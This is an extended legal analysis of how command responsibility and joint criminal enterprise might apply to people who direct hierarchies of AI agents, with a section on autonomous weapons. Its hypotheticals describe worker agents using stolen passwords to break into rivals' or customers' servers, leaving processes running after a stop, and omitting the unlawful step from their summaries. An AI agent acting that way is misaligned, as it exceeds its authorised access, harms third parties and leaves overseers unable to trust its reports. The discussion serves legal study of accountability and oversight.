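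Article 28 of the Rome Statute contains the ICC's version of command responsibility. Its first paragraph covers military commanders and people who effectively act as commanders, and its second covers other superiors, such as ministers and company directors. Both require that the superior had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes, had some form of knowledge of those crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. Some judges and scholars add that the failure must have contributed to the crimes.

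Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies only to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so a prosecutor could not use it against the manager of a logistics company over a stolen price list. But no other body of law defines in such detail what it means to be in charge of others and fail to stop them, and a legislature or court that wanted a similar rule for AI agents would probably start with it. Whether a machine can be a subordinate is disputed. The tests are still worth applying to agents on the assumption that it can, because they also help to show what a director could reasonably have done.

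### Effective control

Effective control is the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to submit them to the authorities. Even substantial influence is not enough. The Bemba trial judges treated control as mainly a matter of evidence and listed ten signs of it, including the power to give orders, subordinates' compliance with them, the power to reorganize units, replace people, and send forces in or pull them out, and control of weapons, communications and money. Orders that subordinates ignored, or a chain of command that barely worked, would suggest a lack of control.

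Spadaro (2023) observes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that several of these signs, such as promotion, discipline and ideology, make sense only for humans. Most of the others have a counterpart in software.

Permissions are the closest match to control of weapons. A director who decides which passwords, tools and network addresses her agents can use has a material ability to prevent a class of crimes before any agent starts work. A worker agent that cannot connect to the rival's server cannot break into it, however it interprets its goal.

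The director also needs a stop function that works. Zamani describes human control as meaningful only if it can change what the system does, for instance by redefining or aborting its mission. A button that halts the orchestrator but leaves 40 workers running gives her control over only the orchestrator. A program that a worker has already started on somebody else's computer is also outside her control if it keeps running after the worker stops. She can find out how much control she has only by testing the button.

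A stop function can prevent a crime only if the time between the first visible sign and the harm is longer than the director needs to receive an alert, understand it and act. Suppose a worker finds the password at noon, logs in five seconds later and has copied the price list by 12:02. The manager receives the alert immediately but takes six minutes to read it and press stop, so the stop function gave her no ability to prevent that break-in. If the worker goes back every hour for fresh prices, though, she could have prevented the break-in at one o'clock and all those after it.

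Finally, the director needs authority over the orchestrator's delegations. The trial judges held that the number of intermediaries between a commander and the soldiers who commit the crimes does not matter, provided he has effective control over those soldiers. An orchestrator in the middle would therefore not protect the director. But if she cannot see or restrict how it creates workers and gives them passwords, she is like a general whose officers recruit soldiers he has never heard of. She may still be able to shut everything down, which would usually be enough for control, but her other means of control are weak.

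More than one person can have effective control at once. The engineer who set the permissions, the employee on shift and the executive who can cancel the project might all have it. This partly answers the worry that responsibility disappears when a company divides the work, although each person would still need the required knowledge to be held responsible.

### More power than a general, and less

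In principle, a director of AI agents has powers that no commander has ever had. She can pause every agent at once, change all their standing instructions in a second, read their messages to one another, and perhaps restore the files they altered. She doesn't have to worry about desertion or morale. Bemba had to send people across a border to find out what his soldiers had done, but a director may be able to read her agents' logs on her own screen.

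Physical distance therefore hardly matters, and a director could not rely on it as Bemba did. But if an agent has acted inside a rival's network or on a cloud service, much of the evidence belongs to somebody else. The director cannot lawfully search the rival's server without permission, just as Bemba's investigators needed the cooperation of the local authorities. If she rents the model, she also cannot inspect or retrain it.

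Speed and opacity reduce her power further. Coco warns that effective control is harder to establish when a system operates beyond real-time human oversight. Zamani distinguishes systems that need human approval for each use of force, systems that act under human supervision, and systems that take no human input once activated. Zamani considers effective control nearly impossible to prove for the last group. That seems right after launch, but before launch the director of even the most independent agents chooses their permissions and decides whether to start them.

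The timing matters because, as the appeal majority put it, a commander cannot be blamed for failing to do what he had no power to do. Applied mechanically to agents, that principle would protect a director who built a hierarchy she cannot stop. A court could avoid this by looking at what she did while she still had control. The duty to prevent begins before the crime, and the trial judges counted poor training before deployment against Bemba. Launching agents with broad permissions and no way to stop them would be a comparable failure, if she had the required knowledge at that point.

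### Three standards of knowledge

A superior who knows that subordinates are committing crimes, or are about to, meets every version of the knowledge test. As Spadaro sets out, the versions differ in how they treat superiors who don't know.

Under the statutes of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, a superior could be held responsible if he "had reason to know" of his subordinates' crimes. The judges in the Čelebići appeal of 2001 took this to mean that he had information available to him that would have put him on notice. He need not have read it, and it need not have described a particular crime. A report that some soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission could be enough. But the judges refused to convict a superior merely for neglecting to collect information.

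Under Article 28, a military commander can be responsible for crimes that, owing to the circumstances at the time, he "should have known" about. Pre-trial judges in the Bemba case read this in 2009 as a stricter standard, under which a commander must take steps to find out what his troops are doing. The trial judges did not have to settle the point, because they found that Bemba actually knew of the crimes (ICC, 2016).

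Civilian superiors get the most lenient treatment. The University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* reproduces the second paragraph of Article 28, which requires that the superior knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes. Conscious disregard is close to the deliberate avoidance of knowledge that American courts treat as knowledge. The civilian standard would apply to a company manager.

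The differences between the three would matter a great deal for agents, because software keeps many records that nobody reads. The following table applies each of the three to four versions of a manager who doesn't actually know that her workers have previously broken into a computer.

| What happened | "Had reason to know" | "Should have known" | "Consciously disregarded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw a clear alert and dismissed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
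| The alert sat unread in her inbox | Probably | Yes | Only if she suspected what it was |
| The episode was recorded only in long logs | Arguable | Probably | Only if she avoided them on purpose |
| She had never switched logging on | Not without other warnings | Probably | Not without other warnings |

### Logs that nobody could read

The third row will probably be the most common case. If 40 workers each write 5,000 words of logs an hour, they produce 200,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute more than 13 hours to read. A manager could say with some justification that the information was available to her only in theory.

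Reading a sample of the logs would not help a director much. If a thousand task logs contain five break-ins and she reads 50 logs at random, each break-in has a one in 20 chance of being in her sample, so she has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of missing all five. A search could find every login to an outside computer in seconds, so long as the system records logins in a consistent form. A general would be expected to read a one-page list of the villages his soldiers had entered, though not all their letters. Under "should have known", it is sensible to require a director to set up such searches and alerts for the obvious dangers and to look at the results.

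People learn to ignore alerts when a system sends 300 a day and nearly all of them are harmless. A manager who dismissed the one accurate alert among them did see it, but it may not have "clearly indicated" anything to her. If she had chosen the settings herself, or had known for months that the alerts were useless and changed nothing, that excuse would be much weaker under the "should have known" standard, though it might still succeed under the civilian one.

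Summaries written by the agents are harder still. Commanders also depend on reports from the people they are supposed to supervise, and soldiers leave things out. But an officer who sends a false report risks punishment, while an agent may omit the unlawful step from its summary without anything a court would call a motive. A director can fairly rely on a summary for some purposes if she has no reason to distrust it, but not if its contents are themselves suspicious. If the manager's report gives the rival's prices on routes for which the rival has never published any, she has reason to ask how the agents got them.

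It is unsettled how much technical understanding a court should expect. Coco notes that "should have known" could require real foresight about how an AI system behaves, or could allow for its unpredictability. Zamani doubts that the standard makes sense where commanders neither control nor understand the systems they deploy. That doubt is reasonable for the first incident but much weaker by the fifth, because a person can notice that agents keep using stolen passwords without understanding why. A separate difficulty is what a director must know about a particular crime when she has only a statistic about how often agents go wrong.

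### Preventing, punishing and reporting

A superior has three duties: to prevent crimes, to repress them (which includes punishing them afterwards) and to submit them to the competent authorities. Failing in any one can be enough for liability. So a commander who fails to prevent a crime he could have prevented cannot make up for it by punishing the soldiers later. But a commander who has done everything necessary and reasonable within his power isn't liable, even if the crimes happen.

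The ICC judges collected examples of preventive measures from earlier cases. A commander might have to train his forces, obtain reports on whether operations were lawful, give orders aimed at the specific crime rather than routine ones, postpone an operation, or suspend violent subordinates. Directors have equivalents for nearly all of these. Telling an orchestrator to "obey the law" in its standing instructions is like giving a routine order. "Do not use any password that the company did not give you" is aimed at the specific crime. A technical block on outside logins is better than either instruction because it doesn't depend on the agent's obedience.

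Punishment is hard to apply to AI agents. The judges said it serves to bring offenders to justice and to prevent future crimes. Spadaro points out that the threat of punishment deters soldiers but has no effect on an autonomous weapon, and the same presumably holds for AI agents. The only aim left is to prevent repetition, so measures that might replace punishment have to be judged by how well they do that.

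Shutting down the worker that broke in may achieve nothing, even though it resembles dismissal. The worker would probably have ended with its task anyway, and the next one runs on the same model with the same instructions. A shutdown is useful if it covers the whole hierarchy and lasts until somebody has changed whatever led to the break-in. Retraining goes further because it changes every copy, but a company that rents its model usually has to ask the developer to do it. In the meantime, the director can change the instructions, withdraw permissions or switch to another model.

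Under existing law, the duty to punish includes at least a duty to investigate and establish the facts. For agents, this would mean preserving the logs, finding out which workers did the same thing, and checking what they took. The director can do this more easily than a commander can, if she acts before the system deletes the records.

The duty to report also transfers well to directors of AI agents. A commander who cannot discipline offenders himself must refer the matter to somebody who can, and referring it to an authority that doesn't function, or is unlikely to investigate properly, may not count. For a director, the obvious recipient is the model's developer if the model needs fixing, and the police, a regulator or the victim if a crime has occurred. A victim who is told about a stolen password can change it, whereas retraining the model would leave the password exposed. Unlike a general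 who hands over a soldier, a director who reports her agents to the police has no offender to hand over, except possibly herself. A statute imposing this duty would therefore need to deal with the privilege against self-incrimination.

Directors may hand some of this work to another AI agent that monitors the workers. The Bemba appeal offers a useful test for whether they are liable if the monitor fails. The majority said that before blaming a commander for a defective inquiry, a court should ask whether the defects were serious, whether he knew of them, whether they could be corrected, and whether he had the authority to correct them. On that approach, a manager who installed a decent monitor would not be liable merely because it missed a break-in. If she learned that it could not see half the workers and did nothing about it, she would be at serious risk of liability. The dissenters would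 be stricter, because they thought the question was whether the commander had done all that was necessary and reasonable, not whether an inquiry's shortcomings were his fault.

### Does the failure have to cause the crime?

Article 28 makes superiors responsible for crimes committed "as a result of" their failure to exercise control properly. *Separate Opinion of Steiner* (Steiner, 2016), written by one of the three trial judges, recounts two readings of that phrase. The pre-trial judges read it as linking the failure to the crimes. Amnesty International had argued that it describes the superior's criminal responsibility, which results from the failure, so the failure need not have caused the crimes. Amnesty's reading strains the grammar, but it avoids the problem that a failure to punish comes after the crime and cannot have caused it, although it may well encourage later ones.

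The trial judges required some personal connection between the superior and the crime. They said it would be enough to prove that the crimes would have been avoided if he had exercised control properly, but that the law requires less than this, and they did not specify how much less. The pre-trial judges had required only that his failure increased the risk of the crimes.

These standards can lead to different verdicts. Suppose that workers with loose instructions break into a computer in 5% of runs, and that a clear instruction would have reduced this to 2%. The manager gave no such instruction, and a break-in followed. Her omission more than doubled the risk. But if the instruction never provokes break-ins, the chance that it would have prevented this one is (5 − 2)/5, or 60%, which is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If she could instead have blocked the rival's server altogether,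 the chance would be almost 100%, and she would be liable on either standard.

Such percentages would have been guesswork for Bemba's soldiers, and the trial judges gave the hypothetical nature of the question as one reason for not requiring stricter proof. With agents, an expert could run the same task several hundred times with and without the missing safeguard and compare the results. The reruns would have to use the same model and a faithful copy of the original setting. They would show how often the safeguard changes the outcome, but not whether it would have done so on the day. Even so, this is better evidence about the effect of an omission than courts usually get.

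### The manager who did nothing

In version B of the running example, the manager did nothing about the earlier episodes in the logs, and a worker then logged into the rival's server. This section leaves open whether that worker can count as her subordinate.

She had effective control if she could pause the agents or restrict their access, and she had time to act because the warning came from earlier episodes. It would not help her much that the IT department was responsible for the passwords. The ICC judges held that a commander who lacks the formal competence to take a measure must still do what is in his power, which for her might mean pausing the run and telephoning a colleague.

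If she read the logs and understood that the workers would probably do it again, she knew enough to meet any of the knowledge standards. If she never opened them, she might still meet the standard for military commanders, and she might meet the "had reason to know" standard if the record was reasonably easy to find. She would probably not meet the standard for civilians unless she had guessed what the logs contained and avoided reading them.

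The failure to act is the easiest element to prove. Even on the majority's lenient view in Bemba, a superior has to choose some measure that can reasonably be expected to work. Stopping all 40 workers after one minor episode might be disproportionate, but blocking logins to outside computers would barely interfere with their work, since they can collect published tariffs without logging in. Bemba won his appeal after taking several measures that the trial judges thought inadequate, whereas the manager took none. A prosecutor could name the exact setting she should have changed and the day she should have changed it.

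If an employee had stood between her and the agents, much of the uncertainty would disappear. Coco accepts that a superior can be responsible for human subordinates who misuse AI, if the other elements are present. An employee who saw the earlier logins and told the orchestrator to get more data the same way would have committed a crime. Her failure to stop him would easily fit the structure of command responsibility, although his crime would not be one that Article 28 covers.

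A rule modelled on command responsibility would also be harsh on a manager who was merely careless. Spadaro notes a long-standing criticism that the doctrine convicts superiors of their subordinates' crimes when they only failed to act. A manager who had not looked at a log would be guilty of unauthorised access, even though that offence requires intent and knowledge in Britain. Coco notes that many commentators have considered treating the superior's failure as a separate offence of neglecting a duty instead. The manager would then be convicted of her own neglect. The duty could apply even where AI systems are involved, though Coco thinks existing law would first have to change considerably.

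## The Tadić case: joint criminal enterprise

The members of a joint criminal enterprise can be equals, with nobody in charge, and each is responsible for the crimes the others commit in carrying out their shared criminal plan. In its widest form the doctrine also covers crimes nobody planned, so some scholars want to use it when autonomous machines cause harm. The modern doctrine comes from the case of Duško Tadić, whom judges convicted of murdering five men although nobody could prove that he had killed any of them.

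### Five deaths in Jaskići

Tadić, a Bosnian Serb café owner, was the first person tried by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* describes how, in 1992, Serb forces took over Prijedor, in north-western Bosnia, attacked the nearby town of Kozarac and detained non-Serb civilians.

On 14 June that year Tadić went with other armed men to two villages in the district. In Sivci the group took the village's men to a camp and killed nobody. In Jaskići they called residents out of their homes, separated the men from the women and children, beat the men and led most of them away. They fired shots as they arrived and as they left. After the armed men had gone, five men were dead in the village, four of them shot in the head.

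No witness could say who had killed the five men, and the trial judges acquitted Tadić of the killings. They thought a different armed group might have been responsible, partly because nobody had died in Sivci. The appeal judges disagreed because no witness had suggested that a second group was involved (ICTY, 1999). They found that the only reasonable conclusion was that Tadić's own group had killed the men.

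That still didn't identify the killer. The judges accepted that people are guilty only of crimes in which they have somehow taken part. The tribunal's statute covered anyone who planned, instigated, ordered, committed or assisted a crime. It didn't mention common plans, but the judges read "committed" as including participation in a common criminal plan. They reasoned that groups commit most wartime crimes, and that members who don't physically carry out the crimes often make them possible. Calling these members mere helpers might understate their guilt.

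The appeal judges found that Tadić had shared the aim of driving non-Serbs out of the region by inhumane acts, that killings were a foreseeable result, and that he had knowingly taken that risk. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trials, the killings at Jaskići were the only new crime they found him guilty of. After resentencing and another appeal, his sentence was 20 years, the same as before.

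### The three forms

The judges drew the doctrine from trials held after the Second World War, and sorted those trials into three categories.

In the basic form of joint criminal enterprise, the defendant must voluntarily take part in some aspect of a shared plan and, like the other participants, intend the crime. At Almelo in the Netherlands, a British court tried Germans who had killed a captured airman. One had fired, another had given the order, and a third had stayed by the car to keep people away. The court found them all guilty because all had gone there to have him killed. The contribution can be small. American judges at Nuremberg compared auxiliary members of the Nazi killing units to the cook on a pirate ship, who hangs with the rest of the crew even though he did not fight.

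The systemic form comes from trials of concentration camp staff. A prosecutor must prove that there was an organised system of ill-treatment, that the defendant knew what kind of system it was and intended to further it, and that he actively took part in running it. Courts could infer the intent from a senior post. In an Auschwitz case that the ICTY discusses in a footnote, however, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) refused to hold everyone with any role in the camp responsible for all the murders. It reasoned that this would make even a doctor who saved prisoners' lives guilty.

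The extended form deals with crimes outside the plan. Suppose a group agrees to drive people out of a village at gunpoint, and one member shoots a villager. Killing was not part of the agreement. The other members are still responsible for the death if it was a predictable result of the plan and they were reckless or indifferent about it. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, breaks this form down into five requirements:

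1. The defendant and others share a purpose that amounts to a crime or involves one.
2. Somebody commits another crime, outside that purpose.
3. The other crime is a natural and foreseeable consequence of carrying out the purpose.
4. The defendant is aware that it might happen.
5. The defendant nevertheless acts to further the purpose.

A reasonable person in the defendant's position must have been able to foresee the crime, and the defendant must actually have foreseen it. Someone who missed an obvious risk is therefore not liable. But foreseeing that the crime was possible is enough, even if the risk was small.

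The group can be so loose that its members have never met, according to a Rwanda tribunal decision that Winter cites. The defendant's contribution may be lawful in itself, as writing software usually is, though the Yugoslavia tribunal came to require that it be significant. For a leader, approving silence may be enough, but a subordinate who could easily be replaced has to do more. Being replaceable therefore helps a subordinate's defence under joint criminal enterprise, whereas in Roxin's theory of control over an organisation, having replaceable subordinates helps to make the leader a perpetrator.

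The extended form has the weakest foundation of the three. The Tadić judges relied heavily on a lynching in Essen in December 1944. A German captain named Heyer put three captured British airmen under escort, ordered the escort not to interfere if civilians attacked them, and said within the crowd's hearing that the airmen ought to be shot. The crowd beat the airmen and threw them off a bridge. Those who survived the fall were shot or kicked to death. A British court convicted Heyer, the escort and three civilians, although nobody could prove that any of the civilians had struck a fatal blow.

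The court did not explain its verdicts, so the ICTY judges had to rely on the verdicts and the lawyers' arguments. They inferred that the court had convicted some people who meant only to hurt the airmen but could have foreseen that others would kill them. That reading is possible, but the prosecutor had also argued that the crowd knew the airmen "were doomed". If the court believed him, the case looks more like one of shared intent.

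### Brđanin: executors outside the plan

Radoslav Brđanin was a Bosnian Serb politician who headed a regional wartime authority. His trial judges thought that joint criminal enterprise required an agreement between him and the soldiers and police who carried out the crimes. In April 2007 the appeal judges rejected that requirement. A member of the enterprise can be liable for a crime carried out by people outside it, if the crime is part of the common purpose and at least one member used those people to commit it. The member can also be liable for an unplanned crime, if it was foreseeable that those people might commit it and the member willingly took that risk.

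Joint criminal enterprise seems to suit AI agents rather well, because it covers leaders who share a plan and leave the work to executors who may know nothing about it. For the crimes the leaders planned, it would make little difference if the executors were software, since the leaders have all the intent the law requires. The doctrine fits unplanned crimes less well. If a soldier goes beyond his instructions and murders a prisoner, the leaders can share responsibility for his crime, but a worker agent that goes beyond its instructions has committed no crime for which they could share responsibility.

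### Critics and retreats

Winter quotes a joke among lawyers that the doctrine's initials stand for "just convict everybody". A more precise objection, which Winter attributes to Mohamed Badar, concerns the mental element. A member of a joint criminal enterprise may be guilty of a crime after merely foreseeing that it might happen, whereas a person can be convicted of assisting the same crime only if they knew what the perpetrator intended. Winter replies that assistance is the more serious charge and so deserves the higher threshold. But the Tadić judges treated assistance as less serious, and adopted the doctrine partly because calling the members of a group assistants might understate their guilt.

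The Rome Statute, which states adopted a year before the 1999 Tadić appeal judgment, doesn't mention joint criminal enterprise, and judges at the International Criminal Court have since declined to use the doctrine. As Coco explains, they ask instead whether the people accused of jointly committing a crime shared control over it. Each must have made an essential contribution, without which the plan would have failed, and carrying out the plan must have been virtually certain to lead to the crime. A separate provision covers lesser contributions to a crime by a "group of persons" with a common purpose, if the contributor means to further the group's criminal activity or knows that the group intends to commit the crime.

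In May 2010, pre-trial judges at the UN-backed tribunal for the crimes of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia accepted the basic and systemic forms but rejected the extended one. They re-examined the post-war cases and concluded that these did not show that the extended form was part of customary international law in the 1970s, when the crimes took place. Vlastimir Đorđević, a former Serbian police chief, asked the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) to abandon the extended form too, but its judges refused in the *Djordjevic Appeals Judgement* (2014).

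English law had a similar rule from 1985 until 2016. Someone who joined in one crime and foresaw that a companion might commit another was guilty of both if the companion did so. In June 2011, two men named Jogee and Hirsi went to a house in Leicester, where Hirsi stabbed a man to death with a knife from the kitchen. Jogee had been outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement. Applying this rule, the trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had encouraged Hirsi while realising that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm.

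In *R v Jogee*, Hughes and Toulson (2016) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the 1985 rule was a mistake. They held that a companion must intend to assist or encourage the further crime, and that foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer that intent. The judges thought it odd that, for murder, the old rule required the killer to intend death or serious injury but required the companion only to foresee that possibility.

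The correction had limits. Intent can be conditional, as when bank robbers hope not to use their guns but intend to use them if somebody resists. The judges thought Jogee was guilty of at least manslaughter, and a second jury convicted him of it. The judges also said that the change would not automatically undo older convictions.

Other countries kept wider rules. Hughes and Toulson expressly disagreed with Australia's High Court, which accepted foresight as enough. Under Pinkerton v. United States (1946), American federal law makes a conspirator guilty of reasonably foreseeable crimes that other conspirators commit to further the conspiracy. The conspirator need not have foreseen them, so the American rule is in this respect harsher than Tadić.

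### One person and forty agents

Coco points out that every form of joint criminal enterprise requires two or more persons with a common plan. A director with 40 agents has a plan but nobody to share it with. However well the agents coordinate, as those in Anthropic's simulated market did on prices, they can't share a criminal intention because they can't form one. A defendant who ordered the crime is liable for it without any doctrine about groups, so the prosecutor loses little.

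Several people at a company are often involved with a hierarchy of agents. An executive, an engineer and a manager could easily share a plan, but in the running example the plan is to beat a rival's prices, which is lawful. According to Winter, a legal plan that "later goes awry" is not enough. Versions B and C, in which nobody ordered the break-in, therefore fall outside the doctrine however many people are involved.

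A lawful plan can become a criminal one. The Tadić judges accepted that a common purpose may arise on the spot and that a court may infer it from how people act together. Suppose the manager and the engineer both read the logs, discuss the stolen password and agree to leave it in place because the results are useful. They now share a plan to gain unauthorised access, and a prosecutor could rely on the basic form's reasoning. If each read the logs alone and did nothing, there would be two separate failures to act and no common plan. The same messages between colleagues that show who knew what would probably also show whether they had agreed on a plan.

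### Can the doctrine reach developers?

Winter proposes that responsibility should shift to the programmers who write software for autonomous weapons, because they gain influence over the choice of targets as soldiers lose it. Ordinary charges seldom succeed, because hardly any programmer intends to cause war crimes. The extended form of joint criminal enterprise might succeed, because it requires only that the programmer joined a criminal plan and foresaw a further crime.

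Winter proposes that courts presume that programmers inside the military could foresee violations and that ordinary commercial programmers could not. There would be no presumption for defence contractors. Courts would also have to consider what each person built. Somebody who worked on target recognition probably knew its weaknesses, while somebody who worked on navigation may not have known that the code would end up in a weapon. To help prosecutors, Winter suggests that states record who contributed to each weapon and what they did.

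Few military programmers would meet the proposal's first requirement, a common criminal plan. Winter expects their common purpose to be, in most cases, preparing to fight an enemy. That is ordinarily lawful, so it can't be the criminal plan on which the other requirements depend. Programmers who knowingly build weapons for a campaign of ethnic cleansing would meet the first requirement, but most of them could face more direct charges.

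Foreseeability is harder to settle. Coco doubts whether anyone can foresee the crimes of a system that behaves unpredictably. Winter thinks machine learning may make weapons more predictable than soldiers, and cites AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that won 99.8% of its games against other programs. But a program can win almost every game with moves nobody expected, and criminal liability depends on how a system acts, not only on whether it succeeds. Winter's argument from the Stakić case is stronger. Milomir Stakić, who led the wartime authorities in Prijedor, could foresee that convicted criminals escorting Muslim prisoners would harm some of them, even if he couldn't foresee which prisoners or how. By the same reasoning, a person who can't predict any particular login can still foresee that agents with access to stolen passwords will misuse them.

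Coco's most important objection is to the second requirement. Under the extended form, a person shares responsibility for a crime outside the plan, so somebody must have committed that crime with the mental element it requires. If the conduct is entirely a machine's, or no human had the required state of mind, Coco thinks there is no crime for which the other members can share responsibility.

Winter partly concedes this, writing that the programmer's liability depends on another person's crime, so that if the case against the officer who deployed the weapon fails, the case against the programmer fails too. Yet Winter also suggests that an accidental violation would be enough. Both statements can be true only if the accident is itself a crime, for example because the officer was reckless and recklessness is sufficient for that offence. Coco is right about most accidents, so the doctrine fails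 in the cases for which Winter wanted it, where the machine did something no human intended.

The developer of a general-purpose AI model is even less likely to be liable than Winter's programmers, because it sells the same product to hospitals, banks and logistics companies. But a programmer who strips the safeguards from a model for a gang of fraudsters, knowing what they want it for, could share the gang's plan in the ordinary way. The gang's human members would have the required guilty minds.

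### Two managers and a fraud

Suppose two managers at the logistics company, Vera and Paul, agree to cheat its customers by billing them for fuel surcharges that don't exist. They plan to use an orchestrator with 40 worker agents to write and send the invoices. Vera designs the false charges and Paul runs the agents. To make an invoice more convincing, one worker agent uses a password it found to log into a customer's server and copy the delivery records. The managers had never discussed breaking into anything.

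Joint criminal enterprise applies only to international crimes, so neither manager would face that charge by name, but national laws on group crime deal with the same problem. Both managers are plainly guilty of the fraud because they intended it and each did part of the work. In many countries, their agreement to commit it was a crime before any agent started.

Criminal liability for the break-in depends on what Paul knew. If the worker agent logged in without asking anybody, no one had the state of mind required for the offence of unauthorised access. Four of Winter's five requirements might be met, including a criminal plan and a foreseeable result, but the fifth, a further crime, is missing. If the agent asked for permission and Paul clicked "approve", knowing that the password was stolen, Paul committed the offence through the agent. Vera might then share responsibility for it.

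| Paul's and Vera's part in the login | Vera under the reasoning in Tadić | Vera under Jogee |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knew of it | Not liable | Not liable |
| Paul approved it, and it had never occurred to Vera | Not liable | Not liable |
| Paul approved it, and Vera had foreseen that he might | Liable, if it was also objectively foreseeable | Liable only if she intended to help or encourage him |
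| Paul approved it, and they had agreed he should if necessary | Liable | Liable |

Only the third row produces different results. Hughes and Toulson describe an English case that resembles it. In 1831 a court tried one of two men who had gone out at night to steal apples. His companion had badly injured a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to convict the defendant of the attack only if the two men had also meant to resist capture with extreme violence. Vera's lawyer would argue that she intended only the crime they had planned. The prosecutor would look for signs of conditional intent, such as a message telling Paul to get the delivery records "one way or another".

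Suppose Vera knows that Paul, who is impatient, approves the use of a stolen password in about one run in 50, and the fraud will take 100 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that he approves it at least once is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Vera would have been aware of the possibility from the first run, as the extended form requires. At the International Criminal Court, 87% would probably fall short of virtual certainty. An English jury could treat that probability as strong evidence that she intended to support whatever Paul did, but could still acquit her if it thought she had hoped he would refuse and had given him no encouragement.

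If neither manager knew about the login, the prosecutor can pursue only the fraud. The break-in could still lengthen Vera and Paul's prison sentences, even though neither is guilty of it, because English judges passing sentence must consider any harm that an offence caused or "might foreseeably have caused".

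## Autonomous weapons: can a machine be a subordinate?

Joint criminal enterprise can't make anyone share responsibility for a crime that nobody committed, and command responsibility has the same problem. Lawyers have debated it mostly in connection with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Armies were among the first organisations to plan for such machines, and they have a chain of command and a body of law that makes commanders answer for their soldiers. Lawyers therefore asked whether a machine that replaced a soldier could also count as a subordinate under that law.

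### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) sets out the moral problem in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI is in control.

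Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He thinks the officer who launched the aircraft isn't responsible either, because the officer influenced its choices but didn't determine them. The machine can't be guilty, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which Sparrow doesn't expect machines to have in the foreseeable future. He thinks a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, so using such weapons would be unethical. This is one of the best-known arguments for a responsibility gap.

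The main reply is that the officer accepted the risk when he launched the weapon. An artillery officer likewise answers for shells that land off target, although he can't predict where each one will fall. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their targets. He compares those to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commander to fully control and too immature to be blamed.

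Sparrow's argument therefore depends on the claim that a machine's choices can relieve the officer of responsibility even though the machine can't bear any. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that it is incoherent to suppose a weapon could make genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. That goes too far, since a ten-year-old makes genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. But the law on child soldiers also counts against Sparrow. Under the Rome Statute it is a war crime to use children under 15 in fighting, and a commander who sends a child to kill a civilian can be a perpetrator whether or not the child is criminally responsible. It is hard to see why a machine's choice should relieve a commander of responsibility when a child's doesn't.

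A smaller gap remains because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and an officer may have known that the weapon was risky without wanting or expecting it to bomb prisoners. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by arguing that responsibility can be spread over many people in the military chain of command. This helps to identify who might be responsible, but it doesn't show that any of them had the required intent or knowledge.

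### Twenty seconds per name

Sparrow also doubted that human approval would solve the problem. A fighter pilot who relies on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe may have no time to check the labels before acting on them.

Press reports from the war in Gaza describe something similar on a much larger scale. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) collects these reports, some of which rely on Israeli intelligence officers. In these reports, a system called Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and another called Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on their similarity to known militants, using information such as their WhatsApp groups and how often they change phones. Anyone who scored above a threshold, which changed over time, became a potential target. At first Lavender marked as many as 37,000 men. Officers reportedly used it widely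 once they believed it was right about 90% of the time. An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean that about 3,700 men were on it by mistake.

Human analysts had to approve the names. Early in the war, they often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly checking that the target was male. At that speed, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. One intelligence officer recalled constant pressure to produce more targets. In 2024, the Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

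Neither system is an autonomous weapon, since people approved the targets. A prosecutor could identify human subordinates but would still need to prove that they committed a crime. An analyst who believed that a man was a militant did not intend to attack a civilian. In such a case, Scharf and Bazzy ask whether the operator's reliance on the system was a reasonable mistake.

The analyst's mistake can also protect his commander. Spadaro points out that if a weapon's autonomy prevents its operator from forming the required mental state, the operator's superior isn't responsible for the crime either. Similarly, a commander who gives his analysts too little time to understand what they are approving makes it less likely that they commit a crime, and so less likely that a court can convict him as their superior.

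A commander could still be liable for his own decisions. In late 2023, according to Scharf and Bazzy, an AI tool that analysed phone calls estimated the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. People, not the tool, decided that killing Biari was worth the expected harm to civilians, and a court could examine that decision without settling whether a machine can be a subordinate.

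### Why Spadaro thinks a weapon is no subordinate

Spadaro's first premise is that command responsibility concerns a relationship between people. Armies can withdraw, replace and restrict all their weapons, including missiles, but that control doesn't make the weapons subordinates. A commander can delegate authority only to somebody capable of bearing responsibility. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone, but argues that this impression doesn't change the weapon's legal status.

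Spadaro also points out that a superior can't discipline a machine or hand it over for prosecution. Because effective control is the ability to carry out a superior's duties, Spadaro infers that nobody has effective control over a weapon in the legal sense. This inference is weak because a commander who can switch off the weapon can prevent crimes, and it isn't obvious why that ability should be ignored.

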